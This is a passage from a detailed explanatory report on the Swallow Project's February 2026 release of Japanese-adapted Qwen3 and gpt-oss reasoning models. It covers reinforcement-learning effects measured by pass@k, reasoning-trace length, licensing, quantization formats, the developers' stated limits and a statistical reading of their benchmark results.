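A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it gets the right answer more often on problems it could already solve. To find out which had happened, Okazaki compared the SFT and RL versions of Qwen3 Swallow 8B using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

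pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so researchers usually generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

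The table shows how the lead of an RL model would change with k for two imaginary problems.

| Problem | SFT model, one attempt | RL model, one attempt | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 4 | Lead at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models can solve it | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 21 points | 0.3 points |
| Only the RL model can solve it | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 59 points | 97 points |

Okazaki found that the RL model was clearly ahead at k = 1 and that its lead narrowed as k increased. This is the pattern expected if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable; the lead would grow if it made many new problems solvable. Okazaki concludes that reinforcement learning makes correct answers easier to produce, but is not magic that makes unsolvable problems solvable.

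This fits how GRPO works. If the model never solves a problem, every answer gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and Dynamic Sampling discards the group. The model can learn directly only from problems it sometimes gets right. It might still learn to solve harder problems by combining steps it learned on easier ones, so the method does not rule out new abilities.

The shrinking gap does not rule out newly solvable problems either. No score can exceed 100%, so two models that both approach it must end up close together. The average could also hide a few newly solvable problems if the SFT model catches up on many others. Whether a problem counts as solvable depends on how many attempts the model gets. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a model has a 1.6% chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A more direct test would be to run the RL model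 on the problems that the SFT model fails in a thousand attempts and count how many it solves.

Pass@16 is almost useless for measuring reasoning on a multiple-choice test like GPQA, because someone guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. It is more informative for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

For most users, reliability matters most. Someone who asks for help with a tax calculation usually asks once, and could not tell which of 16 answers was correct. Programmers can run each generated program against tests, so the SFT model with many attempts might serve them nearly as well as the RL model, though it would use more computation.

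### How long the traces should be

The reward did not penalise length, and the traces grew longer during reinforcement learning. Nohara and colleagues in Yokota's laboratory studied whether such growth is useful. The Swallow Project lists their paper among the publications for GPT-OSS Swallow, although the experiments used three smaller models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Their training also used GRPO-style advantages and Dynamic Sampling, without a KL term.

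They trained many versions of each model with different penalties for long answers. One of the rewards they tried was

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(accuracy, 1/G)

Accuracy here is the share of successful attempts at that problem, so the penalty is heavier on easy problems, where a long trace is more likely to be unnecessary. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty and leaves the reward that Swallow used.

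In many comparisons, accuracy rose with answer length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Doubling the output limit for one of the models during testing did not change the pattern, so answers cut off at the limit were not the main cause.

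The researchers attribute the decline to individual answers differing more often from the most common answer to each problem, even though that answer was correct more often as traces became longer. Suppose a model with short traces gets 14 of 16 attempts right on one problem and 4 of 16 on another, where 6 attempts give the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 56% (18 of 32), and its most common answer is correct on only the first problem. A model with longer traces might get 10 and 6 right, with its wrong answers scattered. Its accuracy is 50%, but its most common answer is correct on both problems.

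A user could use this by generating several answers and choosing the most common one. Unlike pass@k, this method does not require knowing which answer is correct. It works for mathematics problems, where answers are easy to compare, but not for an essay or a travel itinerary.

It is unclear whether the Swallow traces grew past their best length. On the harder 2025 AIME, both Qwen3 models in the study kept improving as their answers grew longer, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B. *When More Is Less*, a study of trace length, also found that accuracy rises and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B might therefore do best with a shorter trace than Qwen3 Swallow 8B on the same problem, but the team set the same output limit for both and did not reward either for brevity.

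## The release of 20 February 2026: files, licence and stated limits

The Swallow Project's release includes 13 full-size models. Five are finished models, and the other eight, which the project calls experimental, are the same models at earlier stages of training. The project also publishes copies of the finished models that are compressed to use less memory.

| Family | After CPT | After SFT | Finished (after reinforcement learning) | Compressed |
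|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow (8B, 30B-A3B, 32B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | AWQ; GPTQ withdrawn |
| GPT-OSS Swallow (20B, 120B) | No | Yes | Yes | MXFP4, added later |

The experimental versions let outsiders check what each training stage did. For example, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the CPT version of the 30B-A3B with Alibaba's base model. The same comparison isn't possible for GPT-OSS Swallow, because its earliest public version has already been through both CPT and SFT. The Swallow Project does not explain why it left out the CPT-only versions.

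### Open weights, open data and open code

Anyone with a model's parameters can run it or train it further. Repeating the original training also requires the data, code and settings, which are harder to assemble.

The rewritten code and mathematics datasets, SwallowCode-v2 and SwallowMath-v2, are public, and so is the set of technical questions with reasoning traces. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* used the mathematics and coding parts of that set.

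The Japanese web text would be the hardest part to reproduce. Its main source, Common Crawl, is public, and so are the team's programs for extracting text and removing duplicates. But the team has not disclosed the quality classifier's policy or cut-off, so nobody could repeat the final selection exactly.

The Swallow Project also distributes its older test program and the code of its leaderboard website under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It publishes the leaderboard's scores and graphs under CC BY 4.0, which requires credit. The team trained the models with NVIDIA's public software and slime, an open-source reinforcement learning program that the team adapted to gpt-oss.

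The Swallow Project promised a technical paper with the training details for March 2026, but the paper does not seem to have appeared. In June, the page for a later model, Swallow LLM's *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B*, still listed the paper as due in March. FriendliAI (2026), a company that hosts AI models, reproduces a later version of the GPT-OSS Swallow page that no longer mentions the paper. Mizuki and colleagues did publish their experiments in March, but these cover fine-tuning of a test model, not the training of the five released models.

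### What Apache 2.0 allows, and why earlier models could not use it

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, share and sell a work, and keep their changes private. Anyone who shares the work must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work, but a user who sues over such patents loses that protection. It gives no warranty and no right to the developers' trademarks.

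A hospital could therefore fine-tune Qwen3 Swallow 8B on its own records without having to publish the result. If it sold the new model to other hospitals, it would have to meet the licence's conditions for sharing, but it could set any price and add its own terms for its changes.

Most earlier Swallow models came with more restrictions. A model built from Llama inherits Meta's licence, which includes an acceptable use policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Google's terms for Gemma 2 also restrict use of the model. Both companies' terms can extend to a model trained on text generated by Llama or Gemma, even if it was built from a different model.

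According to Swallow LLM, the Llama 3.1 Swallow base models are subject only to Meta's licence, but users of the instruction-tuned versions must also respect Google's restrictions. Meta's and Google's terms both apply to Llama 3.3 Swallow, whose instruction data contained answers generated by Gemma.

Gemma-2-Llama Swallow, by contrast, started from Google's Gemma 2, but some of its programming data was generated by Llama. Swallow LLM therefore also treats it as a derivative of Llama 3.3, which is why its name includes both models.

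To remove these restrictions, the team had to replace both the starting model and its old data, which contained text from Llama and Gemma.

| Training data | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in conversations | Gemma 2 27B wrote them for Llama 3.3 Swallow | gpt-oss-120b wrote new answers, with traces |
| Program code | Llama 3.3 70B rewrote it | Qwen3-235B-A22B rewrote it |
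| Problems for reinforcement learning | None | Mathematics from Dolci, checked for licensing problems |

OpenAI and Alibaba released these two replacement models under Apache 2.0. OpenAI also asks gpt-oss users to obey the law, in a short usage policy.

The team also used the change to improve its code data. According to the Swallow Project (2025), it aimed to make the new dataset three times as large as the first version, and sorted the source files into high, medium and low quality. Rewritten medium-quality files trained better models than high-quality files did, so they make up most of SwallowCode-v2. The project does not explain why, but perhaps Qwen had more to improve in the medium-quality files.

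The models' licence does not automatically cover the training data. SwallowCode-v2 and SwallowMath-v2 have their own Apache 2.0 licence, but the conversations and technical questions build on LMSYS-Chat-1M and NVIDIA's collection. Gpt-oss's licence covers neither source, so a company that wants to train on these datasets needs to check the terms of both the dataset and its source.

The project does not describe its licensing check of Dolci or say what it left out.

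### Fitting the models into less memory

A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, so 32 billion of them need 64 GB. At four bits each, they need 16 GB. The table applies the same calculation to each model's actual size.

| Model | Parameters at 16 bits | Parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 42 GB | 10 GB |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 61 GB | 15 GB |
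| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 66 GB | 16 GB |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 234 GB | 58 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger because they include scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. For example, the Japanese company rinna's 4-bit version of another 32B model, *qwq-bakeneko-32b-gptq-int4*, takes up 19.4 GB.

The computer also needs working memory for the conversation. For each token, Qwen3-32B stores two vectors of 128 numbers for each of eight attention heads in each of 64 layers. That is 131,072 numbers, or 262 kilobytes at 16 bits. A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore needs another 8.6 GB, which would bring the total for a 4-bit Qwen3 Swallow 32B to roughly 28 GB. It could run on a 24 GB graphics card only with shorter conversations or further compression.

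Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the rounding method matters. Suppose the available values are multiples of 0.1 and two of the model's parameters are 0.14 and 0.33. Rounding each to the nearest available value gives 0.1 and 0.3. If both parameters multiply an input of 1, their combined output falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

GPTQ rounds parameters one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. After it rounds 0.14 down to 0.1, it adds the missing 0.04 to the second parameter, which becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.4. The combined output is now 0.50, which is closer to 0.47.

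AWQ protects the parameters that multiply large inputs, because rounding errors there change the output most. If 0.14 multiplies an input of 10, the correct result is 1.4, but rounding the parameter to 0.1 gives 1.0. AWQ might double the parameter to 0.28, which rounds to 0.3, and halve the input to 5, for a result of 1.5.

Both methods need sample text to find out what inputs the parameters usually receive. The team had its models answer 1,024 prompts from the reinforcement learning data. A program then discarded answers that were wrong or had unfinished reasoning traces, which left about 80%. This filter makes sense because the methods try to preserve the model's behaviour on the samples, which could otherwise include endless loops.

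On 23 February, the Swallow Project made the GPTQ versions private because of "significant performance degradation" and told users to choose AWQ. It gave no scores or cause. The samples were all mathematics, which may have been too narrow, but the AWQ versions relied on the same samples. The release pages do not cover how much accuracy the AWQ versions lose, so users should test them on their own tasks, particularly in Japanese.

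GPT-OSS Swallow uses MXFP4, the format in which OpenAI published most of gpt-oss. The format's positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each block of 32 parameters shares an 8-bit scaling factor. With a factor of 0.125, for example, 0.33 becomes 3 × 0.125, or 0.375. Each parameter takes 4.25 bits on average, including its share of the scaling factor.

OpenAI applied this rounding during post-training, so gpt-oss could adapt to it. The page that FriendliAI reproduces describes no such step for Swallow, so Swallow may lose more accuracy in the conversion. But the format makes a large practical difference, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80 GB processor, which could not run the 16-bit Swallow version. The smaller GPT-OSS Swallow model also has an MXFP4 version, FriendliAI's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1 MXFP4*.

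### The developers' stated limits

The team did not train any of the models to use tools. A model that can use tools might, for example, write a request for a weather forecast in a fixed format, and other software then carries out the request and returns the result. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do this, but GPT-OSS Swallow may have lost some of the skill in its later training. The Swallow Project advises anyone who needs tool use to train the model further.

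It also recommends running GPT-OSS Swallow only at medium reasoning effort, the level at which gpt-oss generated the training examples. When Swallow LLM earlier tested the original gpt-oss-120b at high effort, some outputs stopped too early. Qwen3 Swallow has no effort setting and, unlike Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, no switch to turn reasoning off, so it is slower than necessary on simple requests.

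None of the models trained on texts longer than 32,768 tokens. GPT-OSS Swallow can accept longer texts, but the team did not test this. The prompt, reasoning trace and reply must together fit within the limit. A 20,000-token report would leave 12,768 tokens for the trace and reply, about half of what the models could use during reinforcement learning.

A smaller problem is that GPT-OSS Swallow may not identify itself consistently. The standard gpt-oss template identifies the model as ChatGPT, and the Swallow team did not train it to use another name. A company that uses the model in a customer service chatbot should check what name it gives.

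The most serious limit is that the team has not tuned the models for safety or to follow human intentions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, and the two GPT-OSS Swallow models may have kept some of that behaviour. Qwen3 Swallow 8B and 30B-A3B started from base models, so any tendency to refuse would have come mainly from refusals that gpt-oss-120b wrote in the training conversations. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, so it did nothing to preserve refusals in any of the models.

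Organisations that run a model on their own computers keep their data private but lose the filters and monitoring that a commercial provider may supply. Before offering a Swallow model to the public, they would need to test it with harmful and misleading requests in Japanese and English, and probably add a separate filter. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which the Swallow team used to judge web pages, could serve as that filter. A qualified person should check any medical or legal advice the model gives.

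The list of benchmarks in Okazaki's slides includes no safety test, so the developers' published scores are little help in judging safety. Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, led a related project to build medical models that hospitals can run without sending patient data outside. The Institute of Science Tokyo team developed the Qwen3 Swallow models and GPT-OSS Swallow 120B, along with medical versions, as part of this work. The project's public summary lists safety verification among its four tasks and calls the resulting medical model safe, but gives no results.

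### Who paid for the work

A government programme for AI safety research, run by Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), helped fund Qwen3 Swallow. It has the same name as Sakura's project. The Swallow Project also lists funding from AIST's budget for generative AI in the physical domain, an education ministry programme on making AI models transparent and reliable, and a research grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Okazaki adds a Japan Science and Technology Agency programme for finding misaligned behaviour in language models by trying to provoke it.

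The team also had access to ABCI 3.0 through a scheme to speed up AI development. Besides the allocations to Okazaki and Sakura Internet, AIST had one of its own, which it used for GPT-OSS Swallow.

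## The developers' test results in February 2026

The Swallow Project tested all five models with its own software, swallow-evaluation-instruct, and published the scores on the day it released the models. The scores show a clear gain in knowledge of Japan, a large but less certain gain in contest mathematics, and losses in English for two of the models.

### How the team ran the tests

The team wrote new test software, swallow-evaluation-instruct, in 2025 because its older software could not test reasoning models fairly. On multiple-choice questions, the older software took the option that the model rated most probable as its answer, which gave the model no chance to reason. According to the Swallow Project, the new software puts each question to the model as a chat message, without solved examples, and lets it write freely. It then removes the reasoning trace and grades the final answer.

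The prompts specify a format for the final answer, as in the asymptote problem. For MATH-100, according to Okazaki, a program called Math-Verify then compares the model's answer with the correct one algebraically, so a model that writes 0.5 instead of 1/2 should still be marked correct.

The team built its evaluation software on lighteval, a test program from the AI company Hugging Face. The team chose lighteval partly because the program could reproduce DeepSeek-R1's published scores in mathematics, science and programming, and the official scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. This is some evidence that the software scores other developers' models correctly.

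Mizuki and colleagues, who used the same software, list the number of questions in each test. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four events is most likely to happen next. GPQA Diamond contains 198 of GPQA's 448 questions.

| Tests in the Japanese average | Questions | Tests in the English average | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamC-QA | 2,309 | HellaSwag | 10,042 |
| WMT20, English to Japanese | 1,000 | MMLU-Pro | 12,032 |
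| WMT20, Japanese to English | 993 | GPQA Diamond | 198 |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | MATH-500 | 500 |
| GPQA | 448 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 |
| MATH-100 | 99 | LiveCodeBench | 342 |
| JHumanEval | 164 | | |

Each average weights its tests equally, however many questions they have, so one AIME problem affects the English average as much as 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

The Japanese averages are lower than the English ones, mainly because two of the seven Japanese tests are translation tests scored with BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with one reference translation. Even a good translation scores far below 1, and Mizuki and colleagues' models mostly scored about 0.2. If GPT-OSS Swallow 120B scored 0.25 on both translation tests, its Japanese average of 0.642 would imply an average of 0.80 on the other five, the same as its English average.

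Each model could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer. Okazaki says the team used greedy decoding for every test except MT-Bench. But the two programming tests presumably used random sampling too, because the software generates ten programs for each problem and greedy decoding would produce the same program ten times.

The Swallow Project recommends sampling with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, rather than the greedy decoding used in these tests. Suppose the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 73%, 23% and 4%. Top-p then keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%, which removes the third and leaves the other two at 76% and 24%. Greedy decoding would always take the first token, which makes loops more likely. The February scores may therefore understate how well Swallow and its competitors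 would perform for users, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### The averages

The release pages show the comparison models' averages only in graphs, so the last column of the table ranks the models by English average without giving scores. Neither average includes MT-Bench.

| Model | Japanese average | English average | Japanese MT-Bench | English average against OpenAI's or Alibaba's version |
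|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 0.557 | 0.694 | 0.844 | Lower than Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 0.591 | 0.732 | 0.889 | Lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 0.609 | 0.792 | 0.894 | Higher than Qwen3-32B |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 0.606 | 0.788 | 0.872 | Higher than gpt-oss-20b |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 0.642 | 0.804 | 0.916 | Higher than gpt-oss-120b |

On the seven Japanese tests, the two GPT-OSS Swallow models and Qwen3 Swallow 32B each beat their starting model on six and did slightly worse on the other. The 120B got one fewer MATH-100 problem right, the 32B scored 0.1 points lower in translation into English, and the 20B scored slightly lower on JHumanEval. Qwen3 Swallow 8B beat Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on five tests, tied on MATH-100 and lost on MMLU-ProX.

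The three models the team built from finished reasoning models have higher English averages than the originals. The two it built from base models have lower English averages than Alibaba's own versions, and the 30B-A3B scored lower on many individual tests.

To explain the 8B's English results, the Swallow Project says that it prioritises Japanese over English and that its CPT recipe may have room for improvement. The table suggests that post-training also played a part. All three Qwen3 Swallow models were trained on the same CPT text, but only the 32B inherited Alibaba's post-training, and only the 32B came out ahead in English. However, two models are a small sample, and the 32B also has the most active parameters of the three. Still, Okazaki's claim that the team's post-training matches Alibaba's fits the Japanese scores better than the English ones, and the Japanese scores also benefited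 from 210 billion tokens of new text.

### Which changes could be chance

A test is a sample of the questions someone might ask. With 60 different AIME problems, both models would have scored somewhat differently, and the gap between them would have changed too. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For the difference between two models that each answer about half of n questions correctly, it is

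standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For AIME, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(0.5/60), or 9.1 points. A difference of more than two standard errors, or 18.3 points, would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The 18.3-point limit is cautious because the standard error is smaller when scores are far from 50% and when both models answer the same questions, as they did here.

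The table applies it to the main changes that the Swallow Project reports, with each change converted into questions.

| Test | Model | Change in points | Questions | Cautious limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamC-QA | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +13.0 | 300 | 2.9 |
| JamC-QA | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | +11.4 | 263 | 2.9 |
| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | +4.6 | 106 | 2.9 |
| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | +3.6 | 83 | 2.9 |
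| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 32B | +3.9 | 90 | 2.9 |
| GPQA, Japanese | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +4.2 | 19 | 6.7 |
| GPQA, Japanese | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | +3.8 | 17 | 6.7 |
| GPQA, Japanese | Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | +3.8 | 17 | 6.7 |
| GPQA, Japanese | Qwen3 Swallow 32B | +3.6 | 16 | 6.7 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +23.3 | 14 | 18.3 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | +15.0 | 9 | 18.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, English | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | −8.6 | 17 | 10.1 |

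All five JamC-QA gains exceed the limit, as does the 20B's gain on AIME. For the other gains, it helps that both models answered the same questions. The difference between their scores depends only on the problems that one model solved and the other missed. If chance alone decided which model solved each of those, the typical net difference would be the square root of their number.

GPT-OSS Swallow 120B solved nine more of the 60 AIME problems than gpt-oss-120b. If it solved 12 that gpt-oss-120b missed and missed 3 that gpt-oss-120b solved, the models disagreed on 15. Chance would typically produce a difference of √15, or about 3.9, so a gain of nine is 2.3 times as large and probably real. If the figures were 17 and 8, chance would typically produce a difference of 5, and nine would be unremarkable. The gain is at least two standard errors if the models disagreed on no more than 20 problems.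 The project could settle this by publishing the models' answers to each question.

Thirteen tests and five models give 65 comparisons. If the added training had changed nothing, about three of them would still have passed that statistical test by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the JamC-QA result, which appears in every model, but it could explain any single striking number.

### Knowledge of Japan

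The JamC-QA gains are the best-supported result of the release. The test is large, its questions are not translations, and continual pre-training on Japanese web text should produce this kind of gain.

OpenAI's models gained about three times as much as Alibaba's. They probably had more room to improve, since OpenAI trained them mostly on English. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.635 on JEMHopQA, an older test of knowledge in Japanese, while the Swallow team's Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.658. The team also trained the GPT-OSS models on twice as much new text as the Qwen3 models.

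The amount of text is probably the smaller part of the explanation. Mizuki and colleagues' experimental 8B model gained 7 points on JamC-QA after training on only 52 billion tokens, a quarter of what the released 8B model received. The released model gained 4.6 points, but the two gains are not strictly comparable, because the experimental model was compared with Alibaba's base model and the released one with Alibaba's finished model. Still, quadrupling the text does not seem to have come close to quadrupling the knowledge gained.

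BLEU scores for translation into Japanese also rose, by 7.3 points for the 30B-A3B and 2.6 for the 32B. The calculation above does not apply to BLEU, which is not a share of correct answers, but 7.3 points is a large gain on a test where Mizuki and colleagues' student model scored 0.236.

### Contest mathematics, and a doubt about the baseline

The AIME gains are the largest in the release and the hardest to interpret. According to SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows AI hardware, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b at medium effort scored 80.4% on the 2024 exams and almost the same on the 2025 exams. A 15.0-point gain over that score would bring Swallow to about 95%, slightly above gpt-oss-120b's average at high effort.

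OpenAI's model card lists a score of about 76% for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, over the same two years at medium effort. Adding 23.3 points would bring it to about 99%, or all but one of the 60 problems, which is hard to believe of a 20B model.

The more likely explanation is that gpt-oss did worse in the Swallow team's test than in OpenAI's. Greedy decoding is the most probable cause, because if gpt-oss got stuck in loops, it would have failed problems it could normally solve. Swallow may have got stuck less often because its training discouraged unfinished traces. That would be an improvement for anyone who uses greedy decoding, but it would be little evidence of better mathematical ability, and much of the gain could disappear at the recommended settings.

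The AIME result has a large effect on the English averages. The 20B model's 23.3-point gain on AIME adds 3.9 points to its average. Its other English scores moved only slightly up or down, so nearly all of its English lead over gpt-oss-20b comes from 14 mathematics problems.

### Science in two languages

No single model's gain on Japanese GPQA is clearly beyond chance. The 32B answered 16 more questions correctly than Qwen3-32B, which would pass the two-standard-error test only if the two models disagreed on at most 64 of the 448 questions. On a test this hard, they could easily disagree on more. But the score rose for all five models, including the 120B, for which the Swallow Project does not state the amount. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five would rise only once in 32 times. The results are not fully independent, because the models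 took the same test and share much of their training, but a small general improvement seems more likely than not.

In English, the 120B's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 8.6 points, or 17 questions. The fall is inside the cautious limit, but it would pass the stricter test unless the 120B and gpt-oss-120b disagreed on more than 72 of the 198 questions. Disagreement on more than a third of the test would be surprising because the 120B is a further-trained copy of gpt-oss-120b, so the fall probably wasn't due to chance.

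The 120B model's lower English score is unlikely to reflect a loss of scientific knowledge, because the model improved on the Japanese version, which contains translations of the same 198 questions. The more likely cause is how the model handles English prompts or how the team ran the test.

The Swallow Project suggests greedy decoding as a possible cause but leaves the question for future work. Loops in a couple of dozen answers would be enough to explain the loss. Another possible cause is the English conversations in the 120B's training data. In Mizuki and colleagues' experiments, adding English conversations to the training data made failures on the English GPQA more common and lowered the score by 6.2 points. However, GPT-OSS Swallow 20B also trained on English conversations, and its English losses were slight.

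The project has since run tests that bear on both this fall and the AIME gains. Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B-RL-v0.1-MXFP4* (2026), the page for the compressed 120B, gives results from random sampling at the recommended temperature and top-p, as does the page for the compressed 20B, which FriendliAI reproduces. If the GPQA gap closes under those settings, greedy decoding caused it. A remaining gap would be harder to explain, because compression may also have reduced the models' accuracy.

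The model pages describe the models' reasoning as "on par with" the originals and better on some tasks. This claim is more modest than the one on the release pages, and safer given the doubts about AIME and GPQA.

### The best open models of their size?

The Swallow Project says that four of the five models, all but the 30B-A3B, had the highest Japanese average among open models of their size or smaller in February 2026. The project makes the same claim about the English averages of both GPT-OSS models and the 32B. These claims are probably true of the project's own table, but they depend on several choices.

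GPT-OSS Swallow 20B's first place depends on the size limit. It is the best model of "20B parameters or fewer", but if the limit were 32B, it would come second in both languages, 0.3 points behind Qwen3 Swallow 32B in Japanese and 0.4 behind in English. The limits follow the models' names, which is harmless in itself. The 20B model has 20.9 billion parameters, and the project's leaderboard lists it at 22 billion.

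Those gaps are too small to show which model is better. Assuming plausible scores, such as 80% on AIME and 70% on GPQA, the standard error of one model's English average is about 1.1 points, and that of its Japanese average is roughly 0.6. For someone choosing between the two models on these averages, the 20B is the better choice because it needs less memory and uses about a ninth as many parameters for each token.

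Any claim to be the best open model also depends on which competitors were tested. The Swallow Project's list for 20 February has only nine other instruction-tuned models between the 32B class and 120B, including an earlier Swallow. Only two of the nine, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, are marked as having run with reasoning on. In the 32B class, the list includes the Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba released in April 2025, but not the reasoning version from that July. It does include the July versions of the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The list has no Mistral models, although the team built on Mistral's 7B model in 2024.

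The average also depends on the choice of tests. In its Japanese average, the project replaced JEMHopQA with JamC-QA in October 2025 and added the two translation tests on the day of the release. These three tests measure what Japanese CPT improves most. For the 30B-A3B, the gain in translation into Japanese adds a full point to the average. A Japanese project can reasonably test Japanese knowledge and translation, and the team had used the same translation tests since 2023. A company that wants a model for programming would weight the tests differently and might choose another model.

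The average also left out M-IFEval-Ja, which tests how well models follow instructions in Japanese. The Swallow Project had excluded this test since August 2025, so the exclusion was not meant to make the new models look better. The omission still matters because none of Mizuki and colleagues' ten fine-tuned versions matched their untrained student on the test. The project began to count it in May 2026, along with a similar test in English.

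The team that built the models also chose and ran the tests. It reported losses as well as gains, and it has published the testing software, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the runs. The claim dates from February 2026, and new open models joined the leaderboard within weeks.

### Conversation scores near the ceiling

GPT-OSS Swallow 120B scored 0.916 on the Japanese MT-Bench, level with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct and higher than any other model the team had tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.906, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.897, and Qwen3 Swallow 32B 0.894.

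The Swallow team says the test can no longer distinguish between top models, and does not conclude that its own model converses better than the best from Google and OpenAI. Signs of this appeared in August 2025, when gpt-oss-20b, a model that fits on a good home computer, scored higher than GPT-5.

The test has 80 questions with two turns each. Most of the models GPT-4o graded in early 2026 were newer than GPT-4o, and some were much more capable. If a judge misses invented dates or subtle mistakes, it gives full marks to both careful and careless answers, and scores cluster near the maximum.

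Models seem to score further below the maximum when the judge is stricter. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) used GPT-5.4 to mark the Japanese MT-Bench and gave gpt-oss-20b 7.33 out of 10, Qwen3-8B 7.14 and GPT-4o 7.29. NII and the Swallow team use different software, so their scores are not directly comparable, but none of NII's three scores is close to 10. In May 2026, the Swallow Project replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge so that the marking would catch more invented facts, wrong answers, ignored instructions and off-topic replies.

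M-IFEval-Ja separated the models better even in 2025. It gives instructions that a program can check, such as replying only in hiragana, the basic Japanese syllabary. Even a well-written reply fails that instruction if it contains a single kanji.

The February MT-Bench scores therefore indicate only that all five models can hold a competent conversation in Japanese and that the 8B, at 0.844, is somewhat weaker than the rest. The order of the models scoring above about 0.89 is not informative.

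### Other Japanese reasoning models

The Swallow team compared Qwen3 Swallow 32B with 32B reasoning models that three Japanese companies had already released. The comparison also included Olmo 3 32B Think, which the Allen Institute for AI did not design for Japanese.

| Model | Released | Japanese training | How it learned to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ Bakeneko 32B (rinna) | March 2025 | CPT of Qwen2.5 32B, 18 billion tokens | Chat vector from QwQ |
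| ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0 | April 2025 | CPT of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, 100 billion tokens | Chat vector from QwQ |
| ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B | May 2025 | CPT of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | February 2026 | CPT of Qwen3-32B, 210 billion tokens | Inherited, then SFT and RLVR |

Qwen3 Swallow 32B had the highest average of the group and no clear weakness on any test. The other three Japanese models are nine to eleven months older and start from Qwen2.5, so part of the lead comes from Alibaba's progress between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The comparison with Qwen3-32B better shows what the Swallow team added.

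rinna and ABEJA used almost no training to make their models reason. A chat vector is the difference between two models' parameters, the same trick that gave Llama 3 Swallow some of Meta's instruction tuning. QwQ is an Alibaba reasoning model built from Qwen2.5. If a parameter is 0.20 in Qwen2.5 and 0.26 in QwQ, the vector's value for it is 0.06. If Japanese training has moved the same parameter to 0.23, adding the vector makes it 0.29. Repeating this for all the parameters produces a model with the new Japanese knowledge and much of QwQ's reasoning.

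Neither model had an obvious weakness, and QwQ Bakeneko was particularly strong on JamC-QA after only 18 billion tokens of CPT, less than a tenth of Swallow's. The Swallow team calls chat vectors highly effective but notes that they work only within one family of models. They also require a base model to subtract, and OpenAI has not published one for gpt-oss, nor has Alibaba for Qwen3-32B. Alibaba has published both the base and the finished model for the 8B and 30B-A3B. Making Swallow versions of these with a chat vector would have taken little compute and provided a useful comparison, particularly because both models got worse in English.

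Olmo 3 scored lower on JamC-QA and translation into Japanese but fairly high on Japanese mathematics and programming. This agrees with Mizuki and colleagues' finding that technical reasoning transfers from English.

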